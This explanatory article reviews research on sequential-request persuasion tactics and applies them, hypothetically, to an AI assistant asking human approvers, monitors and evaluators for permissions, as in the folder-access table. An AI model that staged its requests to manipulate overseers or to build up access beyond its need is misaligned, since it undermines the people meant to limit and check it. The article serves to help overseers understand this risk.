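# Incremental concession tactics and the manipulation of human overseers by AI

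## What are incremental concession tactics, and how could an AI use them on an overseer?

Incremental concession tactics get a person to grant a request by first presenting another request, or a different version of the same one. The request the persuader really wants granted is the target request. Traders and fundraisers used such tactics long before anyone studied them, and social psychologists have tested them in experiments since the 1960s. According to *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016), the research usually starts when a psychologist notices a trick that car dealers or waiters use. The psychologist runs an experiment to find out whether the trick raises compliance (the granting of a request), and then runs several more to find out why.

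A conversational AI that carries out long tasks has to ask people for things, often its overseers, the people whose job is to judge or limit what it does. If the order of requests can influence a customer's decision, it might influence an overseer's too. Psychologists have run a great many experiments in which people make requests of other people, but very few in which an AI makes them. The definitions below come from the human research, and the examples involving an AI are hypothetical.

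### Four tactics

In the foot-in-the-door technique, a person makes a small request and, once the listener grants it, makes the larger request they wanted granted. In Dolinski's example, a wife gets her husband to confirm that they will paint the hallway, then suggests remodeling the bathroom too, since there will be a mess anyway.

Door-in-the-face works in the opposite direction: the persuader opens with a demand so large that the listener refuses it, then retreats to the target request. The reference publisher EBSCO gives the example of a flea market shopper who offers $5 for an item priced at $100, is refused, and then offers $50. The vendor may now accept, even if $50 would have seemed too low as an opening offer.

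In the low-ball, the persuader gets the listener to agree on good terms and then makes the terms worse. Burger and Caputo (2015) describe a salesperson who agrees on the price of a car with a customer and shortly afterwards "discovers" that the owner would lose money at that price, so the car will cost $500 more. Both the low-ball and foot-in-the-door start by getting the listener to agree to something, and people easily confuse them. Foot-in-the-door uses two separate requests, so the listener could grant the small one and stop there, whereas the low-ball worsens the terms of a single request after the listener has accepted it.

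The remaining tactic, that's-not-all, depends on timing. *The “that’s-not-all” compliance-gaining technique* (Lee, Moon and Feeley, 2019) defines it as naming a price and then lowering it or adding an extra product before the listener has responded. For example, a stallholder says that the cookies cost 75 cents, pauses, and adds that this is the price for two packages.

The tactics differ in who makes the concessions. With foot-in-the-door, the overseer would concede one step after another. With the low-ball, the overseer would agree to good terms, then keep to the agreement after giving those terms up. With door-in-the-face, the AI would visibly back down to draw a concession in return. With that's-not-all, the AI would also improve its offer, but before the overseer had refused anything, so the tactic only marginally belongs in this group.

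A textbook table, Macmillan's *Four Compliance Techniques*, divides the tactics along the same line. It attributes foot-in-the-door and the low-ball to consistency, the wish to act in keeping with what one has already said or done, and the other two to reciprocity, the sense that one should return a favour or a concession. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) likewise place foot-in-the-door and the low-ball among the consistency strategies, in which a small preparatory act makes people more likely to accept a more demanding target request. The division helps readers remember the tactics, but it is not settled psychology. Dolinski reports that researchers still dispute the mechanism behind most of them; some hold, for instance, that door-in-the-face works through guilt at having refused. The dispute matters for AI because a person can want to be consistent with an earlier decision whoever asked for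 it, but it is an open question whether people feel guilty towards software or feel that they owe it something.

### The overseer and the folder

Overseers do three different jobs. An evaluator tests an AI system, often before its release. The system may ask for a hint, more time, another tool, or a second look at an answer the evaluator marked wrong. A monitor reviews what a system does in use, from logs or transcripts. Most requests to a monitor are to let something pass, whether by accepting an explanation for an odd action, closing an alert, or treating actions of that kind as routine from then on. An approver grants or refuses permission for actions such as running a command, opening a file, spending money, or writing to someone outside the organisation.

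Of the three, the approver is most like the people in the psychologists' experiments, who hear a request and answer yes or no. Evaluators and monitors make less explicit concessions, such as giving a lenient mark or closing an alert. Because this looks like an exercise of judgement, the overseer may not notice having granted a request.

A coding assistant repairing a program might ask an approver for permission to read one folder. Later it might ask for access to another folder, permission to change files as well as read them, and eventually access to the whole project. The same example can show how an AI could use each of the four tactics.

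| Tactic | What comes first | The approver's response | Target request | Who gives ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Permission to read one folder | Grants it | Permission to change files in the whole project | The approver, step by step |
| Door-in-the-face | Full control of the server | Refuses it | Permission to change files in the whole project | The assistant, then the approver |
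| Low-ball | Permission to change files for one hour, with a review of every change | Grants it | The same permission for a week, without review | The approver, after agreeing |
| That's-not-all | Permission to change files for a week | Has not yet answered | The same permission for one day, with a log of every change | The assistant, before any answer |

### Sequence effect and accumulation

An AI assistant that starts with access to one folder and ends with access to the whole project may have gained that access in either of two ways, and each requires different evidence to establish.

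In a sequence effect, earlier requests change the approver's answer to the target request. For example, an approver who would have refused access to the whole project on Monday grants it on Friday because of the four small approvals in between. A psychology textbook from W. W. Norton refers to this effect when it links foot-in-the-door to the "slippery slope" that politicians warn about, and compares human behaviour to a ball gathering momentum as it rolls downhill.

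The other route, accumulation, works even if earlier approvals don't make later ones more likely. Suppose the assistant asks for ten folders on ten different days, and the approver grants each request nine times in ten, regardless of earlier decisions. The assistant will get all ten folders about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and if it can repeat refused requests, it will eventually get them all. If it had asked for all ten at once, the approver might have noticed that one folder holds passwords and another holds the program that uses them, and refused. Each decision was as sound as it would have been in isolation, but the approver never considered the ten folders together.

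A sequence effect can also occur without accumulation, for example when the permission to read the first folder has expired before the larger request arrives. Psychologists' experiments measure sequence effects, not accumulation, which an organisation can find only by adding up what it has granted. So if the experiments turned out to be weak, or did not carry over to AI, there would be just as much reason to worry about accumulation.

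### When is it manipulation?

Neither a sequence effect nor accumulation implies that the AI did anything wrong. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting their biases rather than by giving them good reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, similarly define it as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion, in their account, has open goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the listener room to think them over. They treat coercion and nudging as separate categories, because coercion restricts a person's options by force and nudging changes how a choice is laid out.

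When a coding assistant asks for access to a second folder because the fault turned out to be there, it is doing ordinary work and giving a reason the approver can check. Asking this way is even good practice, since security engineers generally prefer a program to hold only the access it needs at the moment. But a program that follows this rule will make a series of small, growing requests, which from the outside looks just like the foot-in-the-door tactic.

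The difference between honest and manipulative requests is mostly in what the assistant knew and intended. An assistant that asks for an hour, learns halfway through the job that it needs longer, and says so is revising an estimate. If it knew from the start that an hour wouldn't be enough and named that figure to get approval, it was low-balling. Similarly, an assistant that settles for less after its first request is rejected is simply negotiating if it sincerely preferred that request, but it is misleading the approver if it inflated the request to make the real one look modest. A useful test is whether the approver would still have agreed after seeing the whole plan, including the reason for the order of the requests. If the staging was honest, they would have. But an approver usually sees only the messages, which can be identical in both cases.

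Intent matters much less to the effect on the approver. If granting one request makes the next easier to grant, this may happen whether or not the order was planned, so an assistant with no manipulative aim could still benefit from it. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes the word "deliberately", so it would not cover this case, but an overseer would still have reason to care.

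Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm requires that the attempt change a belief or action in a way that goes against the person's interests. An assistant that inflates a demand so that an approver will accept a smaller one does process harm even if the approver refuses both. The researchers therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative moves separately from how much people change their minds or conduct, and they found that the frequency of such moves does not reliably predict their success. Research on incremental concession tactics thus needs to test both whether AI systems use them and whether they work.

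### How experimenters measure a tactic

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign people to one of two groups. One group goes through the whole tactic, and the other, the direct-request control, hears only the target request. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in compliance beyond what chance would produce is the sequence effect.

Experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique need to separate the effect of the earlier request from the effect of having met the persuader, because people do more for an acquaintance than for a stranger. In their 1966 experiments, which Dolinski believes were probably the first on any technique of social influence, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser therefore added a group that received an earlier telephone call with no request in it. Experimenters also need to count everyone randomly assigned to the foot-in-the-door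 group, including people who refuse the small opening request. Dropping those people would mean comparing a more compliant group with an unselected control group.

An experimenter who expects a yes may also bias the result by smiling more or holding the listener's gaze. Dolinski recommends that students who want to avoid this use an L-shaped corridor. One experimenter stands at the corner with the list of random assignments, and two colleagues stand at the ends, out of each other's sight. When the experimenter at the corner gives a signal, such as taking off a pair of glasses, the colleague at one end makes the opening request to a passer-by. The colleague at the other end later makes the target request without knowing whether that passer-by has already heard the opening one.

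Studies of AI influence don't necessarily test whether the order of requests matters. In nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, people either talked with a model for at least five exchanges or read fixed information cards. This design can detect whether conversation with the model changes people's views and choices more than the cards do, but it can't detect an effect of request order because no group hears the target request alone.

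Experimenters also have to decide whether to count compliance as verbal, when a person says yes, or behavioural, when the person carries out the request. In one low-ball study, researchers recorded both whether students agreed to come to a laboratory at seven in the morning and whether they came. Dolinski trusts what people do much more than what they say, and he trusts their predictions about themselves least. His students predicted that a stranger's light touch on the arm would make them refuse to sign a petition, but in experiments touch makes people more likely to agree.

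Researchers usually report the result as an odds ratio or as a correlation, r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experimenters ask 200 approvers for permission to change files in a project. In the direct-request control 30 of 100 agree. The other 100 first hear a request to read one folder, and 40 of them go on to grant the target request. The odds of compliance are the number who agree divided by the number who do not:

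- direct request: 30/70 ≈ 0.43
- small request first: 40/60 ≈ 0.67
- odds ratio: 0.67/0.43 ≈ 1.56

Compliance among approvers rose from 30 to 40 per cent, an increase of a third. This gives an odds ratio of 1.56, where 1 would mean no effect. People often misread that figure as meaning that approvers became 56 per cent more likely to agree.

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. For a table of four counts it is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

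r = (40 × 70 − 60 × 30) / √(100 × 100 × 70 × 130) ≈ 0.10

When the two groups are the same size and about half of the people comply overall, r is roughly the difference between the groups' compliance rates, so an r of 0.10 means that about ten more people in a hundred comply. Squaring r gives the "share of variance explained", which is only one per cent here and makes the same effect look negligible.

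Even if the small request had no effect, an experiment of this size would show a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven by chance. Researchers therefore pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) pooled 35 years of research on the door-in-the-face tactic and found an r of 0.126 for verbal compliance and 0.052 for behavioural compliance, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. By the rule of thumb, about thirteen more people in a hundred say yes, and perhaps five more do what they were asked.

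It is hard to say which of these figures better predicts how an approver would behave. In most experiments, people agree to a request hours or days before they have to act on it, so they can change their minds or fail to turn up. An approver who clicks "allow" agrees to the request and carries it out with the same click.

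## Does agreeing to a small request lead people to agree to a larger one?

On average, people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, but the effect is much smaller than the most famous experiments suggest. In all the foot-in-the-door experiments discussed here, the requests came from people, not an AI. Someone who gets a string of small approval requests from a coding assistant is only partly like the participants in those experiments. Which similarities and differences matter depends on why agreeing to a small request would affect later decisions, and psychologists still disagree about that.

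### The household inventory and the road sign

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) describes two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In one, the researchers telephoned 156 housewives from the local directory and asked whether five or six men from a consumers' group could spend two hours in their homes counting and classifying the household products. The researchers had already called most of these women three days earlier. They asked one group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. They asked a second group the same thing, but told those who agreed that they were only lining up respondents for now. They described the organisation and its survey to a third group without requesting anything. The control group got no earlier call.

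In the other experiment, the researchers picked every third or fourth home along a number of residential blocks. They asked residents for permission to put a large, badly lettered road-safety sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide much of the house. Two weeks earlier, everyone except the control group had received a small request, either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

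| Experiment | Earlier contact | Granted the target request |
|---|---|---|
| Household inventory | Request to answer questions about soap, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Household inventory | The same request, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Household inventory | A description of the organisation, no request | 27.8% |
| Household inventory | None | 22% |
| Road-safety sign | Request to display a small road-safety sign | 76.0% of 25 |
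| Road-safety sign | Request to sign a road-safety petition | 47.8% of 23 |
| Road-safety sign | Request to display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 47.6% of 21 |
| Road-safety sign | Request to sign a "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 47.4% of 19 |
| Road-safety sign | None | 16.7% of 24 |

In the inventory experiment, having heard of the organisation made little difference, so familiarity alone does not explain the result. The women who were asked the soap questions complied far more often than the control group, and chance would produce a gap that size less than one time in a hundred. It is less certain that answering the questions had more effect than merely agreeing to answer them. Compliance was 53 per cent among women who answered and 33 per cent among those who only agreed, but with fewer than forty women in each group, chance would produce a gap that size about one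 time in ten.

The sign experiment gave the larger effect, with an odds ratio of nearly 16 for the small road-safety sign against no earlier request. The petition about California's beauty may be the more surprising result, since it had nothing to do with traffic and still raised compliance from 17 to 47 per cent. A different person made the larger request, behaved as if unconnected with the earlier visitor, and did not know which group a resident belonged to. Liking the earlier visitor or feeling indebted to him therefore can't explain why residents agreed. One weakness is that the researchers assigned whole blocks to conditions, not single households. Neighbours tend to be alike, so the 112 residents provided less information than 112 unrelated people would have.

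The percentages also cover everyone who heard the small request, whether or not they granted it. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a teacher's commentary on the original paper, points out that Freedman and Fraser never report how many residents agreed to the small sign or the petition, only that the groups did not differ much. Some later accounts say nearly everyone agreed, but the commentary reports finding no source for that claim. Counting everyone kept the groups comparable, but it means the sign experiment measured the effect of hearing a small request, which is not quite the same as the effect of granting one.

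In the inventory experiment, about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and none of those who refused later let the men in. So roughly 79 per cent of the women who agreed in the group that got the questions went on to grant the target request. That figure can't be compared with the control group's 22 per cent, because it leaves out the least willing third, while the control group still includes such women.

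### Why would a small yes matter?

Freedman and Fraser suspected that someone who grants a small favour becomes, in his own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Daryl Bem soon developed the idea into self-perception theory, a rival to cognitive dissonance theory. Bem thought that people often learn their own attitudes the way they learn other people's, by watching behaviour. For example, a woman who notices that she watches soap operas every day, though nobody makes her, concludes that she must like them. On this account, foot-in-the-door works because people who grant a small request find no outside reason for doing so, such as pressure or payment, and infer that they are helpful. Agreeing to the larger request then fits their new self-image.

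Another explanation is that people want to be consistent, which requires only that they remember agreeing earlier, not that they see themselves differently. Commitment is narrower because it ties a person to a particular cause or task. A resident with a small road-safety sign in the window has taken a side on road safety, and refusing a large one would mean backing away from that position. Commitment alone can't explain why a petition about natural beauty made people more likely to accept a road-safety sign, but it could explain why agreement rose further, to 76 per cent, when both the cause and the task matched.

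If the technique works through self-perception, it should fail when people have an obvious outside reason for agreeing to the small request. Dolinski describes two experiments that support this prediction. In one, Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) telephoned people to ask for a five-minute interview on pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. In the control group 45 per cent agreed, compared with 64.3 per cent of those who had given the short interview unpaid and 33.3 per cent of those who had been paid for it.

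Uranowitz (1975) gave people a good reason to help, where the other studies had used money. He asked women in supermarkets to guard his shopping bag while he looked for something he had lost. Shortly afterwards, another experimenter dropped a parcel nearby. When the lost item was a one-dollar bill, 80 per cent of the women told the second experimenter about the parcel. When it was a wallet, a good reason to help, only 45 per cent did, not far above the 35 per cent among women who had guarded no bag.

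If these results apply to people overseeing AI, they are mildly reassuring. An approver who gives an assistant access to a folder because it is part of the job, and because the assistant gave a good reason, has little cause to conclude that they agreed because they are an obliging person. Being paid protects overseers less if the mechanism is commitment, since people can be paid for a project and still want to finish it.

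Studies that tried to measure the change in self-image directly have mostly failed to support the theory. Gorassini and Olson (1995) asked people for five to ten minutes' help in preparing an experiment, had them rate their own altruism, and then made a larger request. The small favour raised both the ratings and compliance, but those who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely than the control group to grant the larger request. Burger and Caldwell (2003) did find the expected link. People who had written a short statement in support of the homeless rated themselves as more altruistic, and the rating predicted whether they would join a campaign for the homeless several days later.

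Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, objects that self-perception theorists overlook what happens between the two requests. He had twelve students keep a diary of every request they received over four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 a day and granted 76 per cent. Another twelve, who reported each request by text message instead, recorded 11.8 a day and granted 62 per cent. A participant who does a researcher a favour on Monday will therefore have refused several other people by Thursday, and each refusal should make them see themselves as less helpful. People in the control group will also have granted many requests in the meantime. The theory seems to work only if participants receive no other requests in the interval.

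The diaries come from 24 students at one university, but the objection hardly depends on the exact numbers. Dolinski has since suggested a revised explanation, in which people grant small requests automatically and draw no conclusion from them at the time. They think back to the earlier yes and consider what it implies about them only when a harder request makes them hesitate. If he is right, a forgotten approval should have no effect, and an assistant that began its next request by mentioning the last one would be supplying the memory that the effect depends on.

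There is some weak experimental evidence that a wish for consistency explains the effect. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people care about being consistent, then asked some of them three quick questions about television by telephone before asking everyone to answer a 50-item questionnaire. Among people who cared a great deal, 66 per cent agreed after the small request and 50 per cent without it. Among the rest, the figures were 68 and 71 per cent. This fits the explanation, but with about fifty people in each of the high-scoring groups, a 16-point gap would also arise by chance about one time in ten. Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) found a similar pattern with age. Giving up a toy coupon for poor children made 10- and 11-year-olds more willing to do a dull task for children in hospital a day or two later, but had no effect on 5- and 6-year-olds, who are perhaps too young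 to draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done. Dolinski notes that the youngest children may not change any of their attitudes after one incident.

### Trying and failing

One of Dolinski's own experiments, first published in 2000, separates some of these accounts by using a small request that nobody could grant. A young man stopped passers-by in a Polish city and asked the way to Zubrzyckiego Street, which did not exist. Most people thought for a moment and said they didn't know. About 100 metres further on, a young woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had just failed to give directions, 58 per cent agreed, compared with 34 per cent of people who had been approached only by her (an odds ratio of about 2.7).

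Self-perception fits this result well, because the passers-by had tried to help, and a person can conclude "I am someone who tries to help" from an attempt as well as from a success. A wish to stay consistent with the attempt would also fit, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It does rule out the satisfaction of having done some good, since nobody had received any help. It also rules out commitment in the narrow sense, since the passers-by hadn't joined a cause or begun a task that the woman's request continued.

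It also suggests that a small request can make an overseer more likely to agree to a larger one even if the overseer never gives the AI what it first asked for. An evaluator who looks for a missing file for an assistant and fails to find it has made an effort, and on this evidence the effort could be enough. But the passers-by had no duty to be suspicious of the man asking for directions and no rules about whose bags to watch, whereas an evaluator may be expected to be suspicious of the AI and may have rules about which requests to grant.

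Approvers often answer many small questions in a row, and a French experiment resembles that situation more closely than most of the others do. Dolinski reports that Guéguen, Joule and colleagues (2013) had a young woman ask men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about food. When she asked directly, 30 per cent agreed. When she first asked eight quick questions about odd jobs around the house, chosen so that nearly every answer would be no, 60 per cent agreed. When the answers were nearly all yes, more than 83 per cent agreed.

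Answering the questions was itself a small favour, which would account for the rise to 60 per cent. The rest of the increase seems to come from the habit of saying yes. Dolinski suspects that repeating the word briefly makes people more likely to say it again. If so, the effect should be gone by the next day. He also notes that the researchers counted the men who accepted the survey rather than those who sent it back, and that they had no group whose answers were neither yes nor no. Even so, if a run of easy approvals affects a human overseer in the same way, the risk would be greatest within a single sitting.

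### What the pooled experiments show

By the early 1980s there were enough experiments to combine. Beaman and colleagues (1983) found that nearly half of the studies they collected showed no effect or a reversed one. The two requests were 4.4 days apart on average, and neither the length of the delay nor the size of the first request seemed to matter much. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) found a dependable effect for requests that serve a good cause, and a weaker one when people received a reward for granting the first request. Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) found that the technique worked whether the same person or two different people made the requests.

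Burger (1999) attributed the scattered results to several processes that operate at once, some raising compliance and others lowering it, with their balance depending on the details of the experiment. The technique works best when people carry out the small request rather than merely agree to it, when doing so takes some effort, and when the target request is similar to the small one or continues it. Payment weakens the effect. The effect is also weaker when the same person makes the target request straight after the small one, probably because the listener feels pushed. This does not contradict Fern and colleagues, since the problem comes from combining the same requester with no delay. Even that combination can work, as Reingen (1978) got more donations from students by first asking them a few survey questions about the charity in the same conversation.

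A coding assistant meets only some of Burger's conditions. Its requests usually continue one another, and an approver who clicks "allow" carries out the request immediately. But the click takes almost no effort, the approver earns a salary, and the same assistant may make another request within a minute. Nobody can combine these conditions into a single prediction, because the meta-analyses measured each one across different studies with different people.

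In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) note that the effects in meta-analyses tend to be small and that no later experiment has produced one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. They repeated the household-inventory experiment as directly as they could in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

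Overall compliance also fell between 1966 and 2013, which makes the failed replication harder to interpret. Macmillan Learning questions whether any woman today would let five or six unknown men search her house because of a telephone call. If almost everyone refuses, with or without a small request beforehand, any effect of the small request is hard to detect. The 2013 result may therefore reflect how people now respond to strangers on the telephone more than whether foot-in-the-door works. Still, it shows that repeating the 1966 procedure no longer reliably produces the original result, and an AI's request for access differs from the 1966 consumer survey more than the Ukrainian survey did.

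The mechanism is still in doubt. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk argues that a change in self-image may raise compliance, but also presents data suggesting that "foot-in-the-door" covers two separate strategies with different mechanisms. If so, a single average for the technique combines the effects of both strategies, and some of the variation that Beaman and colleagues found would be expected.

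### When a good deed licenses a refusal

Agreeing to a small request might also make people less likely to agree to a larger one. This could happen through moral licensing, in which a person who has done something good feels free to be less good afterwards. In the best-known demonstration (Monin and Miller, 2001), participants were more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision after they had been given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. On this view, an approver who has been helpful all morning might feel entitled to refuse the next request, and one who has just done a strict, careful review might feel entitled to approve the next item with less scrutiny.

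Earlier meta-analyses of licensing included only studies whose researchers expected to find licensing, which left out the foot-in-the-door experiments. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) combined both kinds of study, but only where the good deed and the later behaviour took place in the same session. Across 217 effects from 31,242 participants, the average was close to zero because the two kinds of study tended to find opposite effects.

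The foot-in-the-door experiments, all of which used requests for good causes, found a standardised difference (Hedges' g) of 0.44 towards doing more good. This is an odds ratio of about 2.2 by the usual conversion. If 30 in 100 approvers would grant a direct request, an effect of this size would raise that to about 49. Both requests came in the same session, so the result is also evidence against a general rule that quick succession spoils the technique, although in some experiments different people made the two requests.

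The 0.44 estimate may be too high. The median experiment had only 74 participants, and small experiments are more likely to be published when they find an effect. Statistical checks gave no sign that failed foot-in-the-door studies were missing. However, none of the 58 unpublished effects among the 217 analyzed came from foot-in-the-door studies, so the foot-in-the-door average is based entirely on published work.

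The licensing effect was weaker. Outside foot-in-the-door studies, people who had done something good were neither more nor less likely to do another good thing (g = 0.03). They were somewhat more likely to do something bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25), but the estimate fell to −0.04, effectively zero, when Ferguson and colleagues corrected for missing studies. A large replication of Monin and Miller's experiment across many laboratories had already found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. These results give little reason to think that granting one request makes an approver refuse the next. A careful review might still lead to a careless one afterwards, but the evidence for that is fragile.

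A good deed leads to more good deeds in foot-in-the-door experiments but has little effect in licensing experiments. Self-perception theory would attribute the difference to whether people had really done something or only imagined it, and whether the two acts belonged to the same area of life. Neither factor mattered once Ferguson and colleagues accounted for which literature a study came from, and they conclude that no current theory explains the pattern well. Unlike most licensing studies, the foot-in-the-door experiments involve a request for a favour followed by a request for a bigger one, so the escalating request may explain more of the effect than the good deed does.

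Their other meta-analysis, of 132 effects from 14,443 participants, examined how people behave after a bad deed. People who had done wrong, or remembered or imagined doing so, afterwards did more good than a control group (g = 0.27), and the researchers found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. This is evidence against the idea that an overseer's standards slide from one lapse to the next. It suggests that an approver who realised the last permission was a mistake would be more inclined to make up for it than to repeat it. But the participants knew what they had done wrong, and an approver who has granted a series of small, reasonable-looking permissions may not think of any of them as a lapse.

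## Does refusing a large request lead people to accept a smaller one?

People who have refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one, as long as the same person makes it soon afterward. The average effect is small, and psychologists disagree about its cause at least as much as they do about the cause of the foot-in-the-door effect. In all the experiments described here, people made requests of other people, so what follows about AI assistants and approvers is inference.

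### The trip to the zoo

Robert Cialdini and colleagues published the first experiments on door-in-the-face in 1975. An experimenter who said he worked with juvenile offenders asked students on the Arizona State University campus to accompany a group of offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Of the students who heard only this request, 16.7 per cent agreed. He first asked others to act as an unpaid counsellor to a young offender for two hours a week over at least two years. They refused, and 50 per cent then agreed to the zoo trip. Dolinski recounts that the researchers also described both jobs to a third group and let them choose. Nobody took the two-year post and 25 per cent took the zoo trip, so knowing about the larger job seems to have had much less effect than turning it down.

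The groups were small. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports a total of 72 students, which works out to 24 per group. Twelve students agreed to the smaller request after refusing the large one, six after hearing both jobs described, and four in the direct-request control. A gap as wide as twelve to four would rarely occur by chance, but twelve to six is weak evidence of a difference.

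In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. The tactic worked only when students saw the person they had refused reduce the request.

A third experiment tested whether persistence alone would increase agreement. The experimenter asked 24 students to take the youngsters to a museum for two hours and then, whatever they answered, to take them to the zoo for two hours. Eight agreed to the museum, and seven of those eight also agreed to the zoo. Of the sixteen who refused the museum, only one agreed to the zoo. In total, eight of 24 agreed to the zoo, the same rate as for the direct request. Asking twice for the same amount of time gained nothing, because nearly everybody gave the same answer twice. If approvers behave like this, an assistant that keeps repeating a refused request to the same person will succeed less often than it would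 if each answer were independent of the previous ones.

| What came before the zoo request | 1975, first experiment | 1975, third experiment | Cologne, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large request, refused | 50.0% | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Both jobs described together | 25.0% | not tested | not tested |
| A request of equal size | not tested | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The often repeated claim that door-in-the-face triples compliance depends on the first experiment's direct-request control group, 24 people who were unusually reluctant to agree. The control group in the third experiment agreed twice as often, and the odds ratio there was about 2.4, compared with 5 in the first.

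### Cologne, 45 years later

FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 1975 work. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the third experiment, with its equal-sized first request, putting the original questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. They had calculated beforehand that they needed 395 people to detect an effect as large as the one Cialdini's team found in that experiment.

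According to passages of the paper that a reader copied to the annotation site Hypothesis (2021), 51.3 per cent agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the two-year post, compared with 37.9 per cent of those who heard only the zoo request. The odds ratio is about 1.7, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred. After an equal-sized request, 29.6 per cent agreed, which is lower than for the zoo request alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

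The researchers excluded anyone who accepted the two-year post. This removed the most willing people, so the true effect may be a little larger than the reported one. In foot-in-the-door studies, by contrast, excluding people based on their first answer exaggerates the effect. The sample was also limited to students, 317 of them women, who were walking alone and were willing to stop and talk to a stranger of their own sex.

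Cialdini's team explained their result by reciprocal concessions. When the experimenter drops the two-year post and asks for an afternoon instead, he appears to make a concession, and the student feels obliged to return it by saying yes. Genschow and colleagues read their results as support for this theory. The equal-sized request fits it, since an experimenter who moves from a museum trip to a zoo trip has conceded nothing. But the same result would follow if students found an afternoon small compared with two years, because a museum trip doesn't make a zoo trip look smaller. The replication is therefore good evidence that the effect is real, but much weaker evidence that reciprocal concessions cause it.

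### The average effect

Meta-analyses find a smaller effect than the zoo experiments suggest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found a correlation of 0.15 for door-in-the-face and 0.17 for foot-in-the-door, even under the best conditions. O'Keefe and Hale pooled the door-in-the-face experiments in 1998 and again in 2001. The later analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.46, according to the review of human research in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). If 30 in 100 approvers would grant a direct request, that ratio means about 38 would grant it after refusing a larger one. Jordan also tried the tactic on language models, and the results differed from one model family to another.

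The most recent review, Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), reports r = 0.14 for verbal compliance, from 89 comparisons, and r = 0.08 for behavioural compliance, from 53. By the rule of thumb, about fourteen more people in a hundred say yes and about eight more do what they agreed to. The behavioural effect is now distinguishable from zero, unlike in the 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe, and newer experiments have tended to find larger behavioural effects than older ones.

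Feeley also found that the tactic increases verbal compliance more when few people would agree to a direct request. This may be partly because compliance has little room to rise when almost everyone would agree anyway. But if the pattern holds for approvers, an inflated opening demand would help an assistant least with routine permissions and most with the ones approvers usually refuse.

### Saying yes and doing it

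A University at Buffalo press release (2012) on the 2012 analysis used charity to illustrate the gap between what people agree to and what they do. The tactic may get people to promise a donation, but it is much less effective at getting them to hand over the money. An approver's click takes effect at once, so the larger figure, for verbal agreement, is probably the better guide to the approver's risk. An approver who regrets the decision a minute later has to withdraw the permission and undo whatever the assistant has done in the meantime.

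Feeley's 2025 results offer some indirect support. For behavioural compliance, the tactic worked better with requests for money than with requests to volunteer, probably because people often give money on the spot, whereas volunteers have to turn up later. The approver is like a donor who gives on the spot.

However, an approver might be harder to persuade than a student who says "yes" to a stranger in a corridor, because the approver knows that the decision will take effect, while the student knows that nothing compels them to appear on Saturday. The pooled figures can't show which consideration matters more, because the verbal and behavioural averages come from partly different sets of studies with different requests.

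People who agree under this tactic don't always back out more often than people who agree to a direct request. For *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance* (1976), Miller, Seligman and colleagues telephoned students to recruit volunteers for a mental health agency and recorded who came to their appointment. Eleven of the thirteen who agreed after refusing a large request turned up, compared with three of the six who agreed to a direct request. The numbers are tiny, but the students who agreed after a refusal evidently didn't all do so just to end the call.

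### Where the effect stops

In 1975, the tactic failed when a different requester made the smaller request. Jordan reports that in later research a new requester reversed the effect, so that people complied less often than when asked for the smaller request directly, unless the first requester stayed present. This limit is hard to apply to AI because an approver may receive a large request from one assistant and a smaller one from another copy of the same model, and could see them as one requester or as two.

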